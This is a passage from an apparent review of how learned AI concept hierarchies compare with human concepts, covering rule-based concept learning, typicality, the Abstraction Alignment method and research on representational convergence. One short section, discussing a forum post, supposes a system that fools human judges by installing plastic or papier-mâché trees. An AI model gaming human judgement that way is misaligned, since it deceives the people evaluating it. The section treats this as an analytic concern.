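Feldman describes difficulty as "directly proportional" to complexity, which is too strong when half of the variation remains unexplained. The task also tested brief memory for a complete list of simple objects, and Chater (2000) asked in *The logic of human learning* how far the result would apply to other concepts. Complexity depends on which words the formulas may use. If "exactly one of" were a basic word, type VI would need only three mentions, fewer than type IV, even though people find type VI the hardest. The experiment therefore supports a particular set of building blocks as well as a preference for short definitions.

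### Rules with exceptions

Outside the laboratory, people see only some of the examples, and some of those may be mislabelled. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, built a model for this situation, called Rational Rules. A small grammar generates definitions by randomly choosing how many alternatives to include and which features each requires. Longer definitions take more choices, so they are less probable. The model then scores each rule by

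$$P(\text{rule}\mid\text{examples})\ \propto\ P(\text{rule})\;e^{-bQ}$$

where $Q$ is the number of examples that the rule gets wrong and $b$ sets how much each error counts.

One test used a category from a 1978 experiment by Medin and Schaffer. Each object has four features, written here as 0 or 1:

- *Members:* 0001, 0101, 0100, 0010, 1000
- *Non-members:* 0011, 1001, 1110, 1111

The rule "the first feature is 0" classifies seven of the nine examples correctly. The longer rule "the first and third are 0, or the second and fourth are 0" classifies all nine correctly. Before any examples are shown, the model assigns the short rule a probability tens of thousands of times higher. The short rule's two errors multiply its score by $e^{-2b}$, so the longer rule overtakes it when $b$ is a little over 5. Showing the examples again has the same effect as raising $b$. The model therefore starts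 with simple rules and moves to more complicated ones with practice.

Although each rule is strict, the model's answers are graded. When $b$ is low, the model spreads probability over several one-feature rules, such as "the first is 0" and "the third is 0". The object 0000 was not among the examples, but it satisfies all of these rules, so the model assigns a high probability that it belongs to the concept. When Nosofsky and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1994, participants also accepted 0000 82% of the time, more often than four of the five members they had studied. Uncertainty about which rule is correct can therefore make one object the best example of a concept. Averages across people can also look graded if each person has settled on a different strict rule.

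Goodman and colleagues report that their model fits both average and individual answers well in several classic experiments, as well as judgements about objects with seven features. They tried eight values of $b$ and reported the best, which gave the model a little freedom to fit the data. They also supplied the features, so the results don't show how people decide which features matter.

Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi (2016), in *A Hierarchical Probabilistic Language-of-Thought Model of Human Visual Concept Learning*, used small programs as rules, much as Bayesian Program Learning does for characters. They showed 30 people three objects, each made of three parts in the pattern A-B-A, and asked which of 24 other objects belonged with them. The program model predicted the answers much better than a standard similarity model. But the similarity model only counted the parts one would have to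 change, so it could not detect that the first part was repeated. The experiment shows that people noticed relations between parts, but a similarity model that included such relations might have predicted their answers as well as the programs did.

### Games, robins and chairs

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that we can't define "game" by looking for what all games have in common. Some involve competition, others skill or luck, and they have only overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family.

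This is a strong argument against defining a concept by conditions that all its members share, but not against every rule. In type IV above, the four members have no feature in common, yet the rule "at least two of round, large and dark" defines the category exactly. Anyone defending such a rule for "game" would still have to say which features to count and how many are enough.

In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found that people readily rate some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. A definition that both birds meet does not explain this difference. However, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found in 1983 that people also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, although "odd number" has a strict definition that they know. We therefore can't use typicality ratings to determine whether a concept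 has a definition.

Rosch's group also found that people favour one level of a hierarchy, the basic level. Someone who sees an armchair will usually call it a "chair" rather than "furniture" or an "armchair". Rosch argued that people favour this level because it is the most informative, since chairs have a lot in common with one another and much less with tables. *Is love an abstract concept?* adds that the useful level depends on the activity. A reader recognises the letter "a" rather than "a letter" or "an 'a' in Times New Roman", though a typographer might care about the font.

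Researchers disagree about whether children also learn the basic level first. *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla* contrasts the view that children learn "dog" before both "poodle" and "animal" with Jean Mandler's view, based on infant studies, that they may learn broad categories first.

### Do everyday categories form a strict tree?

In a strict hierarchy of kinds, if every X is a Y and every Y is a Z, then every X is a Z. *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* (Hampton, 1982) looked for cases in which people reject this conclusion. Twenty students judged whether 80 objects belonged to narrower categories, such as chairs or lamps, and whether each object was furniture. They also judged whether chairs and lamps were furniture.

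All 20 participants agreed that chairs are furniture. Thirteen said that a ski lift's chair is a chair but not furniture, and ten said the same of a car seat. Of the 18 who considered lamps furniture, 15 said that a car headlight is a lamp but not furniture. Overall, in 22% of the relevant sets of judgements, participants placed an item in a category and that category in a broader one, but excluded the item from the broader one. In a second experiment, with 22 students and categories such as sports, birds and tools, the figure was 21%. It ranged from 2% for saws as tools to 44% for knives as kitchen utensils.

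Hampton chose objects that seemed likely to break the chain, so these percentages don't show how often it breaks in general. Double meanings, such as "lamp" for a piece of furniture or for any source of light, could explain at most about half of the cases. If they explained every case, people who answered consistently should have used the furniture meaning and denied that a headlight is a lamp. Hampton checked 44 objects that divided opinion, and the consistent answers were split almost equally between accepting the object in both categories and rejecting it from both.

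Hampton's explanation is that people judge by similarity. A car seat resembles a chair because it has a back and we sit on it. A chair resembles other furniture because it has legs and stands in a home, but a car seat does neither. On this account, "chairs are furniture" means that chairs are typically furniture, which allows for exceptions. In the second experiment, participants still agreed with such statements after judging the exceptions.

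People also fail to pass properties down a hierarchy, even when a statement begins with "all". Jönsson and Hampton, in *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy*, describe experiments by Steven Sloman in the 1990s. Participants read that all animals use norepinephrine as a neurotransmitter. They found the conclusion that all mammals use it more convincing than the conclusion that all reptiles do, although both follow with certainty.

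Jönsson and Hampton found a similar effect with familiar objects. One group of 21 students judged statements such as "All sofas have backrests" and "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests", with each student seeing only one version of each statement. They accepted 72% of the general statements and 51% of the specific ones. In another group, each person judged both versions. In 56 of the 210 cases (27%) where someone accepted the general statement, they rejected the specific one.

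Part of this effect may come from the wording. Mentioning "uncomfortable handmade" sofas suggests that these details matter, so a reader may look for exceptions. *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* reports that the way researchers present the material changes the size of the effect, while logical factors such as the word "all" make little difference. It still describes the sofa answers as clearly mistaken.

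### Can people store a tree in memory?

In an influential 1969 theory, Collins and Quillian proposed that people store a fact such as "breathes" once, under "animal", and reach it from "canary" through "bird". If so, statements that require more steps should take longer to confirm. Experiments with familiar words gave conflicting results, partly because people may have memorised some facts directly. A whale expert, for example, probably knows that killer whales breathe air without working it out.

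Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, avoided this problem by teaching people made-up categories. The first three of their four experiments used coloured shapes, artificial bugs and a tree of new categories, and none gave the results the theory predicted. People took longer over longer paths only in the fourth experiment, in which they memorised pairs of category names. The team concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason with it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

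This leaves hierarchies a real but limited role. Murphy and colleagues argue that people do sometimes infer the properties of a category from the broader categories above it. In their example, a friend buys a new kind of dog called a muffelet, and we can infer that it breathes and has four legs. Similarity can't explain this inference, because we know only that a muffelet is a dog and have no features of muffelets to compare.

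### Purposes, causes and experience

Some categories exist only to serve a goal, such as "things to save from a fire", which might include a child, a passport and a photo album. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou called these goal-derived categories. A typical member is one that serves the goal well, even if it is unlike the other members. For example, the most typical food for a strict diet might have no calories, although most foods in the category have some. *Semantic Representation of Context for Description of Named Rivers*, a paper on terminology databases, summarises research showing that typicality also depends on how often someone has encountered a thing as a member of the category.

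People's concepts also depend on their causal beliefs. In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity can't explain why a category holds together, because any two things are alike in countless ways. In their best-known example, we may conclude that a guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed is drunk. We wouldn't list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people, but drunkenness would explain it. In *Causal essentialism in kinds*, Ahn, Taylor and colleagues found that people believe less strongly that a hidden essence causes a category's visible features when the category is arbitrary than when it seems to be a natural kind. Results from experiments with made-up amoebas may therefore not carry over to natural kinds such as dogs or oaks.

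The kind of property also affects which categories people use to generalise. Shafto (2008) notes that as children develop, they increasingly distinguish between properties such as drinking, which they extend to other animals, and being ridden in, which they extend to other vehicles.

Experience and culture change how people group things. In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) asked several kinds of expert to sort trees. Taxonomists and park maintenance workers relied on physical features, which the two groups weighted differently. Landscape workers sorted the trees by use, but they did not rely on those groups when reasoning about which trees would share a property. One person can therefore organise the same trees in several ways and choose between them according to the task.

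Hampton also cites an anthropological study of plant names in which people considered oaks to be trees and a scrub oak to be an oak, but did not consider a scrub oak to be a tree. The anthropologist Scott Atran, who has studied folk biology among the Maya, argues that scientific theories can't simply replace such everyday knowledge of plants and animals in daily life.

Defenders of rules can accept much of this evidence if they allow uncertainty and exceptions. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* treats rule-following and similarity as special cases of one Bayesian method. This makes the two views harder to tell apart by experiment, a difficulty that Hahn and Chater's *Similarity and rules* also examines. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that no current theory explains all the findings, and that psychologists should probably give up the notion of "concept".

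### What should we compare a learned hierarchy with?

The right human reference depends on the type of hierarchy. For a hierarchy of kinds, we should ask people directly about each pair of concepts, including pairs that skip a level, such as "car seat" and "furniture". WordNet is a fair reference for taxonomic relations, but it would count a model as wrong for rejecting pairs that skip a level even when people reject them too. Neither reference tests the basic level, for which we need the names people choose when they see an object.

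We can compare a part hierarchy with the parts that people name or outline in pictures. We could test the rules for joining the parts against people's own drawings if we want the rules to match human concepts, or against an engineer's drawing if we want them to produce a correct bicycle. Lawson's bicycle study suggests that people's drawings would often join the parts differently from the engineer's.

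For a coarse-to-fine hierarchy, a better comparison is what people can recognise at each stage as a blurred picture sharpens. Taxonomies and lists of parts don't record the order in which people recognise things.

Learned rules and programs should predict which categories people find easy to learn and how they classify new cases. Comparing them with a textbook, such as the music curriculum used to assess information lattice learning, instead measures agreement with what experts have written down. Groups based on topic or use, such as the sparse autoencoder feature for marriage with divorce beneath it, should be compared with people's ratings of how closely ideas are related, or with lists of what people would include for a given purpose. The landscape workers' groups would be a good reference for a model that helps to plan a park, but not for one that predicts which trees will catch the same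 disease.

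## How closely do learned hierarchies match human concepts?

Even with the right human reference, we still have to decide what counts as a match. A learned concept can agree with a human one in at least four ways:

- *Members:* it covers the same familiar cases.
- *Relations:* it has the same parents, parts and close neighbours.
- *Use:* it applies to new cases as people would expect.
- *Name:* people who look at examples of it choose the same word.

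A concept can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an image model has a feature that responds to two circles of equal size, side by side. Several people look at the 20 street photographs that activate it most, and all name it "bicycle". Someone else then uses the name to predict which of 100 other street photographs will activate the feature, and gets 97 right, which makes it an excellent name by the usual standard. But the feature is inactive when a bicycle faces the camera and active on a pair of glasses. The name worked only because almost all the matching circles in the street photographs came from bicycles seen from the side.

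The music students' homework also mostly tested whether they could name the rules, because the students explained the rules in musical terms but did not apply them to new pieces.

### Abstraction Alignment

In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to test whether a model relates concepts to each other as people do. They assume that a model confuses things it treats as similar, so a model with human-like groupings should confuse an oak with a maple more often than with a bus.

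The method needs a human hierarchy, such as WordNet, and the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers. Each concept in the hierarchy gets the total probability of everything below it. Suppose a classifier is unsure about a picture:

| Level | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | oak 0.40, maple 0.35, bus 0.25 | 1.56 bits |
| General | tree 0.75, vehicle 0.25 | 0.81 bits |

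The first measure, abstraction match, is the average drop in entropy from the specific level to the general one:

$$M=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big[H_i(\text{specific})-H_i(\text{general})\big]$$

$D$ is the set of pictures. For this picture the drop is 0.75 bits, so the human grouping accounts for 48% of the model's uncertainty. If the second option had been a mushroom instead of a maple, each of the three options would belong to a different group and the drop would be zero.

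However, merging any two of the options lowers the entropy. Grouping the oak with the bus lowers it by 0.62 bits, and grouping the maple with the bus lowers it by 0.59. The human grouping gives the largest drop of the three, but not by much. We should therefore compare the result with shuffled hierarchies. This matters most when there are few groups, because two classes picked at random are then more likely to share one. With 100 classes in 20 groups of five, they do so only 4% of the time.

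The second measure, concept co-confusion, identifies pairs of concepts between which the model often divides its probability. A split of 0.4 and 0.6 scores 0.97, while a split of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.47. The third, subgraph preference, compares two parts of the hierarchy, such as all the answers more specific than "journalist" and all those more general. It is the proportion of cases in which the highest value in the first part exceeds the highest in the second.

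Boggust and colleagues first examined an image classifier with 67.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping those five classes as "people" removed 74% of the model's uncertainty. But the model concentrated its probability on a single class or a single group in only 18% of its mistakes. In about half, it divided its probability among at least four unrelated concepts.

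Some of the mismatch comes from the reference hierarchy. For one picture, the model divided its probability among shark, whale and dolphin. These animals look similar in such small pictures, but CIFAR-100 groups sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals. It also splits vehicles into two groups, only because every group must contain exactly five classes. A model's hierarchy can therefore differ from CIFAR-100's and still match one based on appearance.

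The team then tested five older language models on sentences with a missing occupation or place. For one composer, a model answered "photographer", which an ordinary test would mark wrong, but all of its probability was on kinds of artist. The models also tended to be too specific. In over 80% of cases, BERT-large preferred answers at least as specific as the correct one to more general ones. On occupations, it preferred a correct answer at any level to a wrong occupation in only about 1% of cases. This figure is low partly because subgraph preference compares the highest score in each set, and there are far more wrong occupations than correct ones.

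In the third study, the team examined a dataset instead of a model. Hospital staff had labelled patients' records with codes from ICD-9, the World Health Organization's hierarchy of diseases and procedures. Four experts checked how the codes in 3,372 records fitted the hierarchy and found many for "other" or "unspecified" conditions, although good practice is often to ask the doctor for details. A model trained on these records could learn what coders do instead of what the standard requires. The World Health Organization had already made the next edition more specific, so part of the fault was in the human hierarchy.

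Abstraction Alignment relies on a model's uncertainty, so it reveals nothing when the model is both correct and certain. It also describes the model's outputs rather than its internal activity. A good score would therefore be evidence that the learned hierarchy matches human concepts, but the hierarchy would still need the faithfulness tests described earlier.

### Similarity at different levels

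A simple way to compare relations directly is to show three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. Choosing the sofa from a poodle, a trout and a sofa means treating the two animals as more alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected such judgements for three kinds of comparison:

- *Coarse:* three things from broadly different categories.
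- *Fine:* three things from the same category.
- *Boundary:* a test of where one category ends and another begins.

They compared several image models with the majority choice of the human participants. Guessing would score 33%.

| Comparison | Original models | After retraining | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

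The original models were good at boundaries between classes, which is what training a classifier rewards. They were much worse at the coarse level, where one standard classifier scored 36%, barely better than guessing. That classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. It could label lizards correctly without placing them near other animals.

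The team fixed much of this by retraining. They adjusted one model to imitate human odd-one-out choices on an existing set of photographs. They used that model to simulate many judgements about other photographs, then retrained the other models on those judgements. Afterwards, the models placed lizards closer to other animals. On the coarse comparisons, the retrained models matched the majority human choice more often than people agreed with each other, because the majority choice is more predictable than any one person's.

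The retrained models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse comparisons, its correlation with how long people took to decide rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The retrained models also did better in 32 of 40 tests that gave them one labelled example of each class. A human-like arrangement of concepts seems to help models handle new cases, although learning to imitate human judgements may have helped in other ways too.

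Including language in training did not remove the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original image models but did substantially worse than the retrained ones.

These results show that a model can separate all the breeds and species correctly and still arrange them into the wrong larger groups, so checking only the lowest level of a learned hierarchy is not enough.

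### Broad categories and typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with more than 40 language models, using three classic psychology datasets. These contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how good an example each item is of its category.

To test whether the models' groupings had the same members as the human categories, the team sorted each model's internal vectors for the words into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the agreement from about 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the input layer and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, two much older methods that give each word one fixed vector, scored close to modern models.

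Agreement was much weaker on typicality. If a model's vectors reflected typicality, "robin" should be closer than "penguin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, and the best result for BERT was 0.38. The layers that separated categories best were even worse at ranking their members by typicality.

The test is rather narrow, though, because a model could store typicality somewhere other than in the distances between word vectors. It also favors Word2Vec and GloVe, whose training produces only word vectors. Results also depend on how researchers question a model. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated similarities from GPT-3, an early large language model, in several ways. Similarities based on its lists of features accounted for 78–89% of the variation in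 human similarities, while those based on its direct ratings of pairs accounted for only 14–51%.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They scored a set of categories $C$ by

$$\mathcal L=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how much knowing an item's category narrows down which item it is. The second is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre of its category, $\bar e_c$. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

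This comparison favours the models because k-means clusters their own vectors to make the second term small, while nobody chose the human categories to suit those vectors. The result shows that human categories are not the tightest groups in a model's space, but it is weak evidence that human concepts are inefficient.

### How do current models use concepts?

Shani and colleagues needed access to internal vectors, so they could not test closed models. For those, researchers have to compare answers. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 96 categories. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the answers with the first examples that people had given in an earlier study:

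| Answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| "Oak" for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| "Tomato" for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| Most common answer, average of 20 categories | 69% | 36% |

When each model had one vote, 92% of the votes went to an answer that at least one person had also given. But the models concentrated on a single answer far more than people did. The most common answer was the same for models and people in only five of the 14 categories with full human data.

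The comparison isn't exact, because the people were American students from around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could. Two thirds of them included the United States among their countries, while the models almost never did. A broader group of people would probably have varied even more.

Some of the models' preferences form before they learn to answer questions. In three open series of models, Parikh gave each base model, trained only to continue text, about six popular answers per category. The base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Further training on example answers brought the models' actual answers much closer to that favourite. A hierarchy based on a chat model's answers could therefore exaggerate how central oaks are to the model's concept of a tree.

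*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar narrowness in longer lists. Compared with people, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o stayed closer to the centre of a category, and each new item they listed was more similar to the one before.

Models differ more from people on abstract concepts. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list properties of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and sorted the properties into four types: senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social matters, and word associations. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer properties involving feelings and internal states. They also differed from people in which nouns they associated with each type of property. Across the nouns, the best model's correlation with people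 was about 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach 0.97. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.26 and 0.30.

The human figure compares averages over many people, so one person's answers would also fall below it, but the gap is still too large to dismiss. It nearly closed in a second experiment, where the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions that the researchers named, such as colour and taste. The best model was about 0.1 below the human correlation. Current models can therefore apply many human distinctions when asked, but they don't rely on them in the same way when they describe a concept freely.

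A model can contain human-like features without using them as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues found features related to the senses and to social matters in two Gemma 3 models. Strengthening these features made the models list more properties of the matching type, but the models did not use them as often as people would, or for the same words.

### How can a name hide a mismatch?

There are now so many features that language models usually name them. One can score a name by having a person or another model use it to predict when the feature will be active. The score depends heavily on which cases the test includes.

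The absorbed "fruit" feature from the earlier example is active on every fruit except apples. Apples make up 1% of words and other fruit 4%. A typical test might use 50 words that activate the feature and 50 random words that don't. Predictions based on the name "fruit" are correct for all of the first 50. Only about one in 96 words that don't activate the feature is an apple, so the second 50 produce half an error on average. The name scores 99.5%, although the feature misses a fifth of all fruit.

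We can catch this by choosing test cases that fit the name, rather than cases that activate the feature. If we collect 100 fruit words in their natural proportions, the feature will be active on only about 80. For the "bicycle" feature from the start of this section, we would collect images of bicycles from every angle. We would also include things that resemble bicycles in one respect, such as glasses and shopping trolleys, to find out whether the name is too narrow.

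Some disagreement remains even with careful tests, because people apply labels differently. When two members of Chlapanis's team independently sorted properties into the four types, they agreed on 69% of them. Such disagreement need not ruin a comparison, since using these human labels instead of a language model's changed the average correlation between models and people by only about 0.01. But if two people agree on 69% of cases, we should not expect a feature to match either of them on 95%.

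Readers may also infer untested relations from names. Someone who reads "fruit" above "apple" in a diagram will assume that every apple is a fruit, that the model treats it as one, and that removing "fruit" would affect apples. The HiCEM user study showed that even the first assumption can fail. A longer label such as "fruit, but inactive on apples" is clumsy but less likely to mislead.

### Will better models converge on our concepts?

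The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth proposed, gives a reason to expect a closer match. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Many different kinds of learner discover and use roughly the same summaries.

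For example, a bicycle contains many atoms, but to predict when it will reach the next junction, we mostly need its position and speed. Any learner making such predictions with limited memory would benefit from the same two quantities. A weaker version of the hypothesis is that there is a small set of useful summaries, and different learners may choose different ones.

*Natural Latents* (2025) works out when one learner's hidden variables can be translated into another's. Suppose one learner sees only the front half of a bicycle, $X_1$, and another only the rear half, $X_2$. A natural latent $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

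$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2),\qquad X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda$$

The first condition means that either half is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and the second means that once we know $\Lambda$, neither half gives any more information about the other. If the wheels always match in size and the two halves have nothing else in common, wheel size meets both conditions. Both learners then have a reason to represent it, even though they never see the same parts. A basket on the handlebars doesn't qualify, because nobody can work it out from the rear half.

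Many datasets have no exact natural latent, and in the interesting cases the latent is usually approximate. So the theory explains why very different learners could share some concepts, but it does not show that "fruit", "game" or "justice" is one of them.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing models with each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that models converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this apparent convergence came from the similarity measures, because larger networks can score as more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. When they corrected for the scores expected by chance, most of the convergence in overall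 structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

This difference matters for hierarchies. Two models might agree perfectly about neighbours, with both placing poodles next to spaniels and terriers. But one could put dogs near wolves while the other puts them near sofas, because dogs and sofas both appear in living rooms. The two hierarchies would then match only at the lowest level. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found the largest differences between models and people at the upper levels. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the hypothesis is about a strong form of agreement, while the evidence for it shows a weak one.

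Newer models show much the same pattern. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that more capable language models still agree better with image models, provided the captions are clear and informative. But agreement between a text model and an image model remained substantially lower than between two models of the same type.

Models could also converge on concepts that differ from human ones. The models Chlapanis and colleagues tested agreed with one another much more than with people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people when listing properties. In Parikh's census, models from more than 20 companies agreed on oaks far more than people did. Agreement between models is therefore at most evidence for the third claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis, not the second.

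It may not even be good evidence for the third. Language models are trained on text that people wrote, often much of the same text, so their concepts could match each other's and ours because they all came from our categories. Finding "fruit" in such a model does not show that a learner with no access to human language would have formed the concept.

Image models offer a somewhat better test. DINOv2 learned from photographs without labels or captions, yet before retraining it had the highest score on Muttenthaler's coarse comparisons, at 57%. A classifier trained on human labels scored 36%. Some human-like structure can therefore come from images alone, but human interests still affected the data, because people took and selected the photographs, usually with a recognisable object in view.

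### A model of our judgements

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a forum post, points out that a model that learns our concept of a tree from what people write could represent either what is actually a tree or the procedure people use to decide whether something is a tree. These differ when people make mistakes, for example when they take a realistic fake tree for a real one.

Training a model to predict human text rewards it for learning what people would call a tree. If park visitors will describe a plastic tree as a tree, the model must do the same to predict their descriptions. Tests of how closely a model's concepts match human ones also reward this, because they compare the model with people's answers.

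The two concepts also lead to different results as goals. A system that aims to make people judge that there are many trees could install convincing plastic ones, which would not help a system that aims to plant as many trees as possible. Finding a feature named "tree" in the model would not tell us which concept we had found, since almost all ordinary examples fit both.

In the comments on the post, a reader suggested that models would learn what trees really are if they acted in the world and received feedback from people. The author replied that people could be fooled there too, for instance if the system replaced a tree with a papier-mâché one. The post allows for a more hopeful case, in which the concept of a real tree also helps the model make its own predictions. A model that predicts which plants will grow next spring would benefit from distinguishing real trees from plastic ones.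 But the author expects the concepts of very capable models to differ more and more from ours, which would make the right feature harder to find.

To tell whether a feature follows human judgment or the truth, we need cases in which people are wrong and we can establish the truth independently. For example, we could show the model a photograph of a plastic tree that people mistake for a real one, together with a laboratory analysis of its leaves. If the model's tree feature stays active, it follows appearances, and if it switches off, it is at least sensitive to evidence that a casual observer would not have.

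### Concepts people lack

A model may also learn a concept that people don't have but can learn. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself without human games, so it could not have copied its concepts from people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge. After studying chess positions that illustrated these concepts, four top grandmasters became better at solving such positions.

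The study suggests that a concept can be new to people without being too hard for them to learn. It does not show that the grandmasters formed the same concepts as AlphaZero, since they may have learned a narrower pattern that worked on those positions. With only four players, it is also hard to tell how much they gained from practice with this type of puzzle. Grandmasters already know a great deal about chess, so a concept they can learn from examples may be too hard for most people.

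Hewitt and colleagues took the opposite route in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) by giving models new words. They added an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and trained the word's vector on examples until the word produced a certain kind of answer. When they trained one word to make the model answer incorrectly and then asked the model what such answers are like, it described them as incorrect. The new words also worked better than a few examples in the prompt for combining several requirements, such as short answers that contain numbers.

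An invented word has an advantage over an ordinary name because its meaning comes from its effect on the model rather than from human associations. The model's description of the word is less reliable. Some questions produced no useful description of some words, so the researchers had another model, Gemini, summarise the answers to a whole questionnaire. A fluent description could also be wrong. One way to check is to replace the word with its description and see whether the model produces the same kind of answer.

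We could use both ideas to test an unnamed concept in a learned hierarchy, such as a group of bicycle frames that a model treats alike because of some unfamiliar proportion. We would show cyclists examples from the group and frames that fall just outside it, then ask them to sort new frames. A second set of cyclists would study a random group of frames before sorting the same new ones. If the first set sorted the new frames as the model does and the second did not, people could learn the concept.
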